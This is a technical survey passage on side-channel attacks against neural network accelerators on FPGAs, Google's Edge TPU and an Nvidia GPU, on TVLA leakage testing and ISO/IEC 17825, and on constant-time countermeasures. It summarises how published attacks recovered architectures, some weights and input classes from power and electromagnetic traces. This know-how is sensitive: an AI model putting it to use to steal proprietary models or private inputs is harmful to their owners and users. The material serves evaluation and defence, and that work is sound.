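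Even on a shared chip, other customers would add noise. The experiments ran one victim and one attacker, and Etim and colleagues know of no closely related study that included more customers. Larger boards also have better voltage regulation, and some researchers have proposed a separate supply for each customer. Dividing the supply could make the attack harder or easier, since a supply shared only by the attacker and victim would keep out other customers' noise.

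### Screening customers' circuits

A provider that wanted to share FPGAs could inspect each customer's design and reject anything that looks like a sensor. Ring oscillators are relatively easy to find because their logic forms a closed loop that ordinary designs rarely need. Lomet and colleagues note that existing tools protect against some of them.

A TDC has no such loop. It consists largely of carry chains, which FPGAs provide for fast addition, and every accelerator uses addition. A checker could look for an unusually long carry chain with a storage element at each step, but a routing delay sensor uses ordinary wires and flip-flops instead of a carry chain. Meyers considers it harder to detect for that reason.

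Attackers can also use complete arithmetic units as sensors, which Lomet and colleagues list among the cases that remain hard to prevent. LeakyDSP, for example, builds its sensor from DSP blocks, the FPGA's standard multipliers. If a provider banned those blocks, it would also ban most neural network accelerators, so a checker would have to analyze how a design uses them.

A checker could reject circuits based on timing, because these sensors sample a signal before it has settled, which a normal design avoids. The check would require the clock speed that the customer will actually use, since a path that is safe at 50 MHz may not be safe at 200 MHz. It would also reject some honest customers' designs. For example, Meyers uses the same kind of sensor to detect hardware faults and unfamiliar inputs while an accelerator is running.

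No inspection of circuits would stop the attack through the board's current sensors, because that attacker submits only software.

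## Studies of commercial accelerators

The buyer of a commercial accelerator usually doesn't know what each register holds, because the manufacturer keeps the design secret. Researchers who attack their own circuits don't have this problem. The product may also have hundreds of times as many multipliers as the arrays in the laboratory experiments. Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP*, used AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU) to test the common assumption that this complexity and the weak signal from any single multiplier protect commercial accelerators from physical attacks.

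### An accelerator with encrypted design files

Anyone can download the DPU's circuit description, but AMD encrypts it. According to *Evil from Within* (2023), the encryption follows IEEE 1735, a standard that lets FPGA tools build a circuit without showing its description to the customer. The paper treats recovering and altering the protected design as feasible, so the encryption is only a partial barrier. Gongye and colleagues instead measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation from outside.

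The outline of a DPU core was already known. A scheduler controls memory transfers and arithmetic, one engine performs convolutions, and a separate unit handles other operations. The configuration in *Evil from Within* divides its on-chip buffer into 34 banks: 16 for layer inputs and outputs, 17 for weights and one for biases. The attached processor calls the DPU repeatedly until it has run every layer.

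This outline does not show which multiplications happen in which clock cycle, and without knowing that, an attacker cannot make the predictions that correlation power analysis (CPA) needs. Etim and colleagues point out that one network can run on many different circuits, and that each circuit's parallelism, scheduling and memory access determine its activity in each cycle.

The DPU's parallelism makes the prediction even harder. The large B4096 configuration processes 8 pixels, 16 input channels and 16 output channels at once, which takes 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 multiplications per cycle. If the circuit stores only the sum of the products from the 16 input channels, each stored value depends on 16 eight-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, as many as a 128-bit encryption key. Control over the inputs helps an attacker so much partly because setting the other 15 channels to zero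 leaves only one unknown weight in the sum.

### What the radiation revealed

Gongye and colleagues used the electromagnetic traces to work out the DPU's data flow and scheduling, then attacked the network running on it. Horváth and colleagues describe the steps of this attack in their review. Each type of layer fetches its data differently, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the trace. The attacker narrows down the filter sizes by assuming common design choices, such as a filter that moves one or two pixels at a time. CPA then recovers the eight-bit weights from carefully chosen inputs, using the Hamming distance between successive running sums to predict the signal.

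The attack by Gongye and colleagues recovered the number and types of layers, the filter sizes and some of the weights. In a comparison of attacks in *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) report that it recovered the topology of a convolutional network on a Zynq ZU3EG chip and the weights of the network's first two layers, but not the padding, strides or activation functions. According to an online summary of their talk, Gongye and colleagues recovered all of a model's parameters, which is a much stronger result than the comparison supports.

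Two layers can be a tiny part of a network. In the image classifier VGG-16, for example, the first two layers have 1,728 and 36,864 weights, about 0.03% of the network's 138 million parameters. The second layer is still important evidence because the attacker could not choose its inputs directly and had to calculate them from the first layer's recovered weights, a step the attack would have to repeat for every later layer.

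A secret schedule also stops protecting a product once someone works it out. Every device with the same version and configuration of the DPU follows the same schedule, so later attackers can start from the published findings. Some attackers may not need the schedule, since Zhang and colleagues could use the board's own current sensors to tell which of 39 networks a DPU was running.

### Filters with nearly identical traces

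Every architecture-recovery method that Horváth and colleagues reviewed assumes that filters are square. This is usually correct, but some networks use other shapes. To test what happens when filters are not square, the researchers recorded the radiation of a commercial Xilinx accelerator on a ZCU104 board while it applied different filters to greyscale images.

They first compared a filter of 1 by 4 pixels with one of 2 by 2, on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Both filters have four weights, and the averaged traces looked almost the same. The only visible difference was a slight one in timing. If a filter is *k_w* pixels wide and *k_h* pixels high, and moves one pixel at a time across an image of *i_w* by *i_h* pixels without padding, the number of positions it can take is

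C = (i_w − k_w + 1) · (i_h − k_h + 1)

and the number of multiplications is *C* times the number of weights. The 2 by 2 filter fits in 223 × 223 = 49,729 positions. The other filter, four pixels wide and one high, fits in 221 × 224 = 49,504. The two layers therefore differ by only 900 multiplications out of about 199,000, or less than half a percent.

Some filters differ in shape but need the same number of multiplications. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, filters of 3 by 4 and 4 by 3 both fit in 650 positions and need 7,800 multiplications. Horváth and colleagues could still tell the two filters' averaged traces apart, presumably because the accelerator handles rows and columns differently and so produces a different pattern for each.

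An attacker who considers only square filters would probably mistake the 1 by 4 filter for a 2 by 2 one and carry the mistake into the attack on the weights. The attacker can avoid this by recording reference traces for more shapes, so choosing unusual filters makes the attack somewhat more work but gives no lasting protection.

Horváth and colleagues also tried to identify the accelerator's input without knowing anything about its network. They recorded the radiation while the same type of board classified handwritten digits. Nobody could distinguish the digits by looking at the traces, so they used 90% of the traces to train and tune a second neural network, of a type designed for speaker recognition. This second network identified the digit in 88.6% of the remaining traces, with an accuracy of 98% for ones but only 79% for nines.

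This attack does not require knowledge of the weights or architecture, which was the main obstacle to earlier attacks on inputs. However, the attacker still needs labelled traces from the same network, and the experiment only identified which of ten digits the accelerator had processed, without reconstructing the image.

### Why early errors spread

A mistake in an early layer carries over into the inputs the attacker calculates for the next. Suppose a first-layer neuron outputs 12, but the attacker calculates 13 because of a slightly wrong weight. If the next weight is 5, the real product is 60, or 111100 in binary, which has four ones. The attacker predicts 65, or 1000001, which has two. A small error can make the prediction for the correct weight wrong, and a wrong weight may then fit the trace better.

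Horváth and colleagues describe the growth of these errors with a simple model. They treat the errors in the first layer's outputs as independent random noise with variance σ². In MobileNet, a compact image classifier, they count 27 first-layer filters that contribute to each value in the second layer. The variances of independent errors add up:

σ² + σ² + … + σ² = 27σ²

The typical error therefore grows by a factor of √27, or about 5.2. This probably overstates the damage, because the correct values also grow when the network adds 27 of them together. But the attacker makes new mistakes in each layer, and these add to those from earlier layers.

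To find out how accurate a stolen copy has to be, Horváth and colleagues added random noise to the weights of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They measured the noise by the correlation between the original and altered weights. If the noise is independent of the weights and its standard deviation is *s* times theirs, this correlation is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + s²)

A correlation of 0.9995 therefore corresponds to noise of about 3% of the spread of the weights, and one of 0.997 to about 8%.

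Among three versions of the same design, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, the deeper networks lost accuracy faster. Factors other than depth also mattered. The 27-layer MobileNet needed a correlation of about 0.9995 to keep its accuracy above 80%, while DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, needed only 0.997.

Horváth and colleagues put the accuracy of existing extraction methods at 99.75% and conclude that this is too low to produce a faithful copy of MobileNet. But by the same criterion, it would be enough for DenseNet-121. The simulation therefore supports a conclusion only about particular networks, and a defender cannot rely on depth alone to make a network safe.

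The noise in the simulation also differs from CPA errors on an FPGA. Eight-bit weights are whole numbers, and an attack usually recovers most of them exactly and gets a few badly wrong, as when Yoshida and colleagues obtained 23 instead of 46. One-bit weights leave even less room for small errors, and the best attack on them in the review recovered every weight correctly. The simulation also starts from a finished copy with noisy weights and does not repeat the extraction layer by layer, so it shows how much error a copy can tolerate but not how much would accumulate during an attack.

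The amount of work is less of a barrier in principle. At 256 guesses for each eight-bit weight, an attacker would have to make about 35 billion guesses for VGG-16 and compare each one with thousands of traces. The traces would also be longer because they have to cover more multiplications.

### Google's Edge TPU

Fixed-function chips are outside the scope of an FPGA designer's control, but they offer a useful comparison because their manufacturers often disclose even less. Google's Edge TPU is a custom chip that runs neural networks in small devices. Its internal architecture, instruction set and compiler are secret. Kurian and colleagues inferred its clock frequency, 500 MHz, from the radiation. An array of 64 by 64 multiply-and-add units at this speed would perform

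64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second,

which is close to the 4 trillion that Google advertises.

Most earlier attacks that recovered a network's architecture used a classifier trained on recordings of known networks, so they failed on configurations absent from those recordings. Kurian and colleagues instead recovered the network one layer at a time. They ran possible versions of a layer on the device, recorded the radiation from each, and compared the recordings with the target's trace. They added the best match to their partial copy of the network, then repeated the process for the next layer. The order matters because earlier layers affect how the device processes later ones.

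Determining the settings one layer at a time greatly reduces the search. If a network had 30 layers with 1,000 possible settings each, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible networks, but the attacker would need to test only 30,000 versions. The method also works on networks whose branches split and rejoin, which earlier attacks had not attempted.

Kurian and colleagues recovered layer types and sizes, strides, padding and activation functions with 99.91% accuracy on networks that included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. Claburn reports in The Register that the attack took about three hours per layer on networks with 28 to 242 layers. At that rate, the smallest network would take three and a half days and the largest about a month.

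The article also describes the method as recreating a model with 99.91% accuracy, but that figure does not measure the accuracy of the copy's predictions. The attack did not recover any weights, so an attacker would still have to train the copy or find its weights some other way.

The experiment also assumes that the attacker can run their own networks on the device, set the target's weights and biases to zero, and send it inputs of a known size. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink to get a better signal, and used one of the device's pins to mark the start of an inference. Someone who owns the device might be able to do all this if the manufacturer has not locked its software, but someone who can only get near it could not.

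The comparison also covers Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, another commercial accelerator. One attack used the device's electromagnetic emissions, but it recovered only a few one-bit weights and assumed that the architecture was known. Another attack obtained weights by reading data that remained in memory after a restart. Side-channel countermeasures would not have prevented this second attack.

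### Weights from an edge GPU

The 2023 BarraCUDA attack recovered convolutional weights and biases from a neural network running on the Jetson Nano, a small computer with an Nvidia GPU. Earlier attacks on GPUs had found only the rough structure of a network. BarraCUDA applies correlation analysis to the GPU's electromagnetic radiation to recover these parameters, which are 16-bit floating-point numbers. Horváth and colleagues list it among the attacks that require known inputs and a known architecture.

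Parallelism does not hide the weights completely, partly because convolution reuses them. A first-layer filter moving across a 224-by-224-pixel image uses each weight about 50,000 times. An attacker who knows when these multiplications occur can combine measurements of many of them from a single trace, which offsets some of the noise from the other units. FPGA accelerators also reuse weights this way.

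### From layer settings to a working copy

The table separates the three things that these studies recovered.

| Product | Platform | Architecture | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD DPU (Gongye and colleagues) | FPGA | Layer types, number of layers, filter sizes | First two layers | Not a target |
| Xilinx accelerator on a ZCU104 (Horváth and colleagues) | FPGA | Different filter shapes told apart | Simulation only | 88.6% of digits identified |
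| Google Edge TPU (Kurian and colleagues) | Custom chip | Layer settings, 99.91% accuracy | Not a target | Not a target |
| Nvidia Jetson Nano (BarraCUDA) | GPU | Known in advance | Convolutional layers | Known in advance |

Side-channel attacks have recovered network architectures from commercial accelerators, and at least some weights from both an FPGA and a GPU, despite the devices' complexity and weak signal. Those obstacles may still protect complete networks, since neither FPGA study produced a working copy of a deep one. But very few teams have tried, so this is weaker evidence than a proof or a thorough failed attempt would be.

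How much of a model a thief needs to recover also depends on what the copy is for. Potluri and Koushanfar distinguish a copy that is about as accurate as the original on ordinary data from one that gives the same output as the original for every input. A competitor may be satisfied with the first kind, but someone who wants to predict exactly when a product will fail needs the second.

If a company uses a published network with its published weights, an attacker who recovers only the architecture may be able to identify the network and download the weights. Recovering the weights of early layers may also reveal little that is private, because developers who adapt a published network to a new task often leave its first layers unchanged and make their own changes in later ones.

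## Statistical tests for leakage

Every power attack relies on traces that differ when the secret data differ. An evaluator can test for that difference directly instead of trying particular attacks, which may miss a leak that a better attack would exploit. The usual method is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which dates from a 2011 workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015) proposed it for encryption hardware in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*. They wanted a test that a laboratory could finish in about six hours without experts in every new attack.

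### The TVLA procedure

The most common version compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs, while the key stays the same.

1. The evaluator mixes fixed and random inputs in a single series of measurements and records one trace for each. If all the fixed inputs came first, a slow change such as the chip warming up would look like a difference between the groups.
2. The evaluator aligns the traces, so that each point in one trace corresponds to the same step of the computation in all the others.
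3. At each point, the evaluator calculates the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of each group of *n* traces, and combines them into Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

4. The evaluator repeats the calculation on a second, independent set of traces. The device fails if t is above 4.5 at the same point in both sets, or below −4.5 in both.

The t-statistic is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard error of that difference. If the true means are equal and the groups are large, t falls outside ±4.5 at a given point about seven times in a million.

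Randomly ordering the fixed and random inputs is safer than strictly alternating them. With alternation, every fixed input would follow a random one and vice versa, so the registers would hold different kinds of leftover data in the two groups. This could itself produce a difference between the groups.

Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on an unprotected AES circuit on an FPGA. Comparing fixed with random inputs gave a t of 190. They also ran targeted tests, which sort the random-input traces by a single intermediate value, such as one bit inside the cipher. The highest t from these tests was 5.5, and two types of targeted test stayed below the threshold. The fixed-versus-random test is more sensitive because a fixed input changes many intermediate values at once, but it does not identify which value leaks.

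In *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA*, Waszkiewicz (2026) recorded 20,000 traces per configuration from an Artix-7 FPGA. In the tested part of the trace, t exceeded the threshold at 84 points in the power measurements and 10 in the electromagnetic ones, so the design failed on both channels. These counts also depend on the sampling rate, the probe and the noise, so they do not show that power leaks eight times as much. Wang and Malnicof (2024) point out in *T-Scope* that TVLA does not measure how difficult a leak is to exploit.

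### How many traces a pass covers

For two groups of *n* traces each, with means that differ by *d* standard deviations, the expected value of t is

t = d · √(n/2)

Suppose the difference is 0.02 standard deviations. The device and its leak are the same in every row of the table, and only the number of traces changes.

| Traces per group | Expected t | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | Pass |
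| 50,000 | 3.2 | Pass |
| 101,250 | 4.5 | Either |
| 500,000 | 10.0 | Fail |

With about 101,000 traces per group, noise puts t below 4.5 half the time. An evaluator needs about 189,000 per group for a 95% chance of detecting this leak with a single set of traces. A TVLA pass therefore means little unless the number of traces is reported with it.

The size of the difference a leakage test should detect depends on what attackers can exploit. In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald attacked AES on an ARM processor, an 8051 microcontroller and a custom radio-tag chip. The smallest differences that led to a successful attack were between 0.04 and 0.06 standard deviations. They also cite attacks that succeeded on masked hardware using up to 500 million traces, so they suggest that evaluators should care about differences as small as 0.001 standard deviations. Reliably detecting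 a difference that small takes about 52 million traces, even if the evaluator tests only a single point.

### False alarms in long traces

Seven false alarms in a million is a low rate for one point, but a trace has many points. With 100,000 independent points, a device without any leak has about an even chance of crossing the threshold somewhere. The chance is somewhat lower in practice, because neighbouring points are usually correlated. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) tested a neural network on a Spartan-6 FPGA using traces of 15 million points each, long enough for about 100 points per test to cross the threshold by chance on average.

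Splitting the traces into two sets and running the test on each removes most false alarms. A real leak crosses the threshold at the same point and in the same direction in both sets, which almost never happens by chance. For 15 million points, the probability of a repeated false alarm is less than one in a thousand. Because each set contains only half of the traces, the expected t for a real leak is about 30% lower.

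Alternatively, the evaluator can raise the threshold so that a test on a long trace is less likely to reject a sound design. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of points. To keep the overall risk at 5% for 15 million points, the threshold has to rise from 4.5 to about 5.9. The evaluator then needs about 70% more traces to detect the same difference, and with too few traces the test may pass a leaky design.

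### Second-order tests

The t-test compares means, so it cannot detect leakage that changes only the spread of the measurements. Masking, which splits each secret into random shares, can leave this kind of leakage.

Suppose a circuit stores a secret bit as two random shares that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1, and that its power draw equals the number of ones in the shares. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, so the power is 0 or 2, with mean 1 and variance 1. If the secret is 1, the shares are 01 or 10, so the power is always 1, with mean 1 and variance 0. An ordinary t-test compares only the means, so it misses the difference in variance.

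To find this difference, a second-order test subtracts the group's mean from each trace at every point, squares the results, and runs the same t-test on the squares. If the circuit handles the two shares at different times, the evaluator has to multiply the deviations at two points instead. A trace with 1,000 points has 499,500 such pairs, and one with 15 million has about 112 trillion, so nobody can test them all on a complete neural network.

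Noise also affects squares and products more than it affects means, so second-order tests usually need more traces. Dubey and colleagues ran a second-order test on their masked network and found no leakage in a million traces, although two-share masking should leave some. Continuing would have taken too long, so they tested 32 copies of one masked logic gate at a much lower clock speed, where the leakage appeared within 500,000 traces. This confirmed that their equipment could detect second-order leakage, but did not show how many traces an attacker would need for the whole network.

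### The international standard

TVLA is the basis of the international standard ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules*. The current edition (2024) replaced the first edition of 2016. Laboratories use the standard to check encryption devices against the two highest of the four security levels in ISO/IEC 19790.

The standard's required tests check for first-order leakage through timing, power and radiation while the device uses a key. Tests for higher-order attacks are not mandatory, nor are tests for template attacks, in which the attacker first records traces from a similar device. The standard is meant to provide repeatable tests at moderate cost, and it rates the resulting assurance as "low to medium". According to the standard, attackers with more resources may still break a device that has passed.

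The 2016 edition set the number of traces directly, at 10,000 for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the edition's threshold as 4.5, whereas Whitnall and Oswald read the edition as accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm at each point. On their reading, a leak-free device with 600 or more points per trace would be more likely to fail than pass, even with the repeated test. Both accounts criticise the edition for ignoring the effect of testing many points.

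According to Saarinen, a 2021 draft of the revised standard started from the smallest difference that the test should detect, which was 0.04 standard deviations for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4. The evaluator calculates the number of traces from this difference and from the acceptable error rates, with a Bonferroni correction. Whitnall and Oswald give the formula for the total number of traces in two equal groups:

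N = 4 · (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here *z₁* is the threshold for t, and *z₂* depends on the acceptable risk of missing a leak (1.645 for a risk of 5%). For a single point and a 5% risk of each type of error, detecting a difference of 0.04 requires about 32,500 traces, and detecting a difference of 0.01 requires about 520,000. With 15 million points and the correction, these numbers rise to about 143,000 and 2.3 million.

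The standard's statistics apply to any circuit, but its purpose limits what it can show about a neural network accelerator. It has no test for weights or images, and its scope excludes the movement of keys over an internal bus, whereas accelerators move weights constantly. Its tests also treat the device as a closed box and do not account for features such as unrelated operations running in parallel, which is normal in an accelerator. A vendor can use the standard's method on an accelerator but still has to choose the inputs, the secret and the criterion for failure.

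### What changes for a neural network

An evaluator of an encryption device usually fixes the key and varies the text. In a neural network, the secret may be the inputs, the weights or the architecture, and the same traces can lead to different conclusions about leakage depending on which it is.

If the input is secret, the evaluator compares traces from one image with traces from many others. The other images should come from the accelerator's normal use, because random pixels differ so much from photographs that they would make the two groups easier to distinguish. An unprotected accelerator will almost certainly fail the test given enough traces, because its power draw depends on the data it processes. The test is more informative for a protected design, or for comparing how many traces two designs need before they fail.

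If the weights are secret and the inputs are public, both groups of traces should use the same list of images and differ only in the weights. Dubey and colleagues varied the images instead, although the weights were their secret. The early part of their traces crossed the threshold, which they attributed to the public pixels entering the circuit. That is plausible, but their test could not have distinguished leakage of the pixels from leakage of the weights at the same moment.

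Saarinen describes a similar problem in newer encryption methods, whose private keys also contain public data. A test that compares a fixed key with random keys gives a positive result even if only the public part leaks, so he recommends test keys that differ only in the secret part.

If the weights are part of the FPGA's configuration, the evaluator has to reload the configuration to change them, which makes it slow to mix the two groups. Compiling a new design for each set of weights would also change the circuit's layout, and the test might detect the change in layout instead of the change in weights. A version of the accelerator that can load new weights while it runs avoids both problems.

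A t-test is of little use when the architecture is the secret, because almost any accelerator fails it immediately. An extra layer, for example, visibly lengthens the trace. The evaluator learns more by testing how many architectures an observer can tell apart.

Longer traces also take much more time and storage to collect and analyze. The accelerator in *BoMaNet* did all its additions on one adder and needed 122 milliseconds per image. Dubey and colleagues spent a week recording two million traces, which filled 28 terabytes, and each plot of t-values took another three days to compute. They estimate that 100 million traces, a number that researchers have used for AES, would take about a year.

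The evaluator can avoid storing the traces by using a method Wang and Malnicof describe, which updates the means and variances after each trace and then discards the trace. For 15 million points and two groups, the means and variances would fit in about half a gigabyte. But the evaluator can't realign the traces or sort them differently afterwards, and recording them takes just as long.

A neural network has no single secret whose recovery marks complete failure, whereas recovering an AES key lets the attacker read every message encrypted with it. Half of a network's weights might be valuable or almost worthless, depending on what the attacker wants, so the evaluator has to define in advance what counts as harm.

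### Semantic leakage in FINN designs

*Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks* (Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues, 2026) defines harm as revealing the class of an input and calls the disclosure of such high-level information semantic leakage. An observer who learns the class may not need to reconstruct the image.

The researchers used FINN to build an image classifier with two-bit weights and ran it at 100 MHz on a ZCU104 board. It sorts small colour photographs into ten classes with 89% accuracy. They recorded a trace of the chip's radiation for each of 10,000 images and used 90% of the traces to train and tune a second neural network, which then predicted the class from each remaining trace. With FINN's automatic settings, the second network was right for 40.1% of the raw traces and 43.8% of the aligned ones, compared with 10% for guessing. An earlier attack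 of the same kind on AMD's closed-source Vitis AI accelerator was more accurate.

The study then compared four versions that stored data and did arithmetic in different parts of the FPGA. Accuracy was lowest, at 34.6%, when lookup tables were used for both, and ranged from 38.1% to 39.6% for the other three versions. With about 1,000 test traces, each figure has an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 percentage points, so this is only weak evidence that lookup tables leak less.

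Folding made a larger difference.

| Folding | Classes predicted correctly | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.2% | 3,144 |
| Medium | 39.2% | 1,531 |
| High | 26.6% | 241 |

The most heavily folded design is 13 times slower than the least folded one, and it still leaks enough for a classifier to do well better than chance. Some of the reduction in leakage may come from how it was measured. The signal from this design appeared at a different place on the board, so the researchers had to move the probe, and the traces were longer and noisier. A classifier designed for long traces might do better.

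A classifier trained on one of the four versions was right only about 10% to 15% of the time on the others. The attacker therefore needs training traces from the same compiled design. Someone who buys a second unit of the same product has that design, but the study did not test whether a classifier trained on one board works on another.

Liu and colleagues also adapted TVLA to this question by using images from one class as the fixed group and images from all other classes as the second. They tested two versions with one-bit weights this way and found similar leakage in both. They did not attack either version with the classifier, so the study does not show whether a high t-value predicts a successful attack.

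A class-based t-test can also miss leaks that the original version would find. Images of the same class differ widely, so their individual effects on the power draw may average out. An accelerator could pass the test for every class and still reveal which of two particular photographs it had processed.

### Other measures of leakage

No single measure covers both the existence of a leak and the damage it can do.

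| Measure | What it gives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TVLA | Whether the means of two groups differ at any point | Leakage in variances or combinations of points, unless the evaluator adds higher-order tests |
| Attack success rate | How often an attack recovers the secret from a given number of traces | Leaks that only a different attack could exploit |
| Key rank | The position of the correct value in the attacker's list of guesses | How well a copy of the whole network would work |
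| Mutual information | How many bits a trace reveals about the secret | Dependence that the statistical model cannot represent |
| Timing-distribution test | Whether run times differ between groups | Any leak that does not affect the run time |

The success rate is the easiest to interpret, but a rate of zero may only mean that the attack was poor. Key rank shows partial progress. Li and colleagues, for example, eventually recovered a weight whose correct value had at first ranked about fiftieth. Rank is less helpful for a whole network, because the ranks of millions of weights do not show how accurate the stolen copy would be.

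Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about a secret *S* after seeing a trace *T*:

I(S; T) = H(S) − H(S | T)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and is 3.32 bits for ten equally likely classes. The attack on the FINN design identified the class with 43.8% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, this means that each trace leaks at least about 0.55 bits about the class on average. The true figure could be much higher, because a better classifier might extract more.

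In principle, mutual information includes every kind of dependence, whether in the mean, the variance or a combination of points, but the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities of traces with hundreds of thousands of points from a limited number of recordings. The evaluator may miss a real dependence by using a simple model, or mistake noise for information by using a complicated one.

Timing tests need only a clock. *Whispering MLaaS*, a 2023 study that Liu and colleagues describe, measured how long PyTorch took to classify images on a CPU and compared the times for each pair of classes with a t-test. Most pairs differed, mainly because max-pooling time depended on the data. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so with a 5% false-positive rate per pair, about two would appear to differ by chance even if none did.

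Comparing average times is not enough to rule out a leak. If one class always takes three milliseconds and another takes either two or four, equally often, their averages are the same but a single measurement distinguishes them. The evaluator should therefore compare the full distributions. On an FPGA with a fixed clock, counting cycles is simpler. An unexpected count reveals that timing depends on the input. Identical counts rule this out only for the inputs tested, whereas a formal proof covers all inputs.

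### A minimum protocol

Someone reading a claim that an accelerator does not leak needs six pieces of information to judge it.

1. The observer. The report should name the signals that the observer can record, and state whether they can choose the inputs or practise on a second device. A test of the whole chip's power does not cover an antenna that picks up only a few multipliers.

2. The secret. The two groups should differ in the secret and nothing else. If the weights are secret, for example, the images should be the same in both groups.

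3. The traces. The number per group, the number of points per trace and the threshold together determine the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect. The evaluator should calculate this before measuring and publish it with the result.

4. The statistical orders. A first-order test is enough for a claim of first-order security. A masked design also needs a second-order test, with a list of the points or pairs that it covered, so that readers know how many traces that part of the protection withstood.

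5. The operating conditions. These include the clock speed, temperature, supply voltage, number format, folding and any other activity on the chip. The evaluator should repeat the test after recompiling the design, because a new layout can change the leakage.

6. A positive control. The evaluator switches the protection off and runs the same test with the same equipment. When Dubey and colleagues disabled the random numbers that their masking needs, t exceeded the threshold throughout the computation. Had the unprotected version passed, a pass for the protected one would have shown only that the measurement was too insensitive to find a leak.

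## Countermeasures for timing and memory traffic

A designer can completely remove input-dependent timing from an accelerator, because the design fixes when each operation happens. Memory traffic is harder to hide, because encryption conceals the data but not the addresses, which the memory chip must receive for every transfer.

### Fixed schedules

Most neural network operations already take the same steps for all data. The table gives replacements for the ones that sometimes don't.

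| Operation | Source of variable timing | Constant-time circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A branch that writes only when the value is negative | A selector that outputs the value or zero in every cycle |
| Max-pooling | A branch after each comparison | Comparators that always run, followed by selectors |
| Sigmoid and tanh | Library routines that take longer for some inputs | An on-chip lookup table, or a formula with a fixed number of steps |
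| Division | Shortcuts for special values | The full number of steps for every input |
| Multiplication by zero | Skipping | The same multiplication as for any other value |

ReLU outputs 0 for a negative number and leaves any other number unchanged. A circuit can choose between these two results without branching, so both take the same time. The first bit of a signed number is 1 if the number is negative. The circuit inverts this bit and ANDs it with each bit of the number. For −5 (11111011), the inverted bit is 0, so the result is 0. For 5 (00000101), the inverted bit is 1, so the result is 5.

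A designer who wants to keep zero-skipping could make the circuit wait after each layer until the longest possible run time has passed. In the earlier timing example, the circuit would finish an image with 60% zero multiplications after about 33,869 cycles, then wait another 50,803 to reach the full 84,672. This would make the timing constant, but the circuit would save energy but no time, and the length of the wait would be visible in a power trace. A limit of 60,000 cycles would save some time, but any image that lets the circuit skip less than about 29% of the multiplications would exceed the limit and be distinguishable by its run time.

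Performing every multiplication, even those by zero, is simpler but uses more energy. If only the user's images are secret, the circuit can still skip multiplications by zero weights.

Engineers who write a circuit in Verilog control what happens in each clock cycle. If they generate it from C code instead, a tool sets the schedule, so they should check the result, ideally with a formal proof.

### Constant-time activation functions

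*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) applies these rules to software on the ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. It covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and two smooth variants of ReLU, GELU and Swish. Ordinary implementations of the smooth functions leak information through timing. GELU, for example, took 1.1 to 6.0 microseconds depending on its input.

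The constant-time versions replace the usual exponential function with a fraction that always takes the same additions, multiplications and single division:

tanh(x) ≈ x · (1 + 5x²/39 + 2x⁴/715 + x⁶/135135) / (1 + 6x²/13 + 10x⁴/429 + 4x⁶/19305)

This approximation is poor for large inputs, so the program returns 1 when *x* is above 4.97 and −1 when *x* is below −4.97. It prepares both results every time and selects one with a mask of all ones or all zeros, much like the ReLU circuit. The other smooth functions reuse the same fraction. Sigmoid, for example, is ½ + ½ tanh(x/2).

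The researchers timed each function five times for every whole number from −500 to 500. All the constant-time versions took exactly 108 cycles, or 1.29 microseconds. A version that supported only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh took 88 cycles.

| Function | Original, average cycles | Constant-time, cycles | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | None |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
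| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.001 |

The original ReLU already took nine cycles for every input. The researchers added dummy arithmetic to make it as slow as the other activation functions, so that an observer cannot tell which function a layer uses. This is worthwhile only if the choice of function must stay secret. A designer who just wants to protect the inputs can keep the fast version.

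On an FPGA, a lookup table gives the same protection with fewer resources. A table for eight-bit inputs and outputs needs 256 entries, or 2,048 bits, so one block RAM could hold 18 of them. Changing the function only requires loading different entries.

The microcontroller study did not test whole networks or leakage through power use or radiation. Its results also depend on the compiler. The mask-based selection stayed free of branches at three optimisation levels, but the researchers warn that whole-program optimisation could reintroduce them.

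They also tested an older defence, which adds a random delay to each function instead of removing the variation in run time. An observer who knew about the defence first recorded 10,000 delayed run times for each of three functions, then timed an unknown function repeatedly and compared the results with these recordings. After about 2,000 measurements, the correct function was clearly the best match.

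Based on the published figures, an observer would probably need far fewer measurements. The delayed run times had a standard deviation of about 4.5 microseconds, and the averages for different functions were at least 2.1 microseconds apart. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the standard error to about 0.45 microseconds, which should be enough to identify the function about 99% of the time. The defence also added almost ten microseconds on average, while the constant-time version of the same three functions took about one microsecond in total.

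### Encrypting the memory

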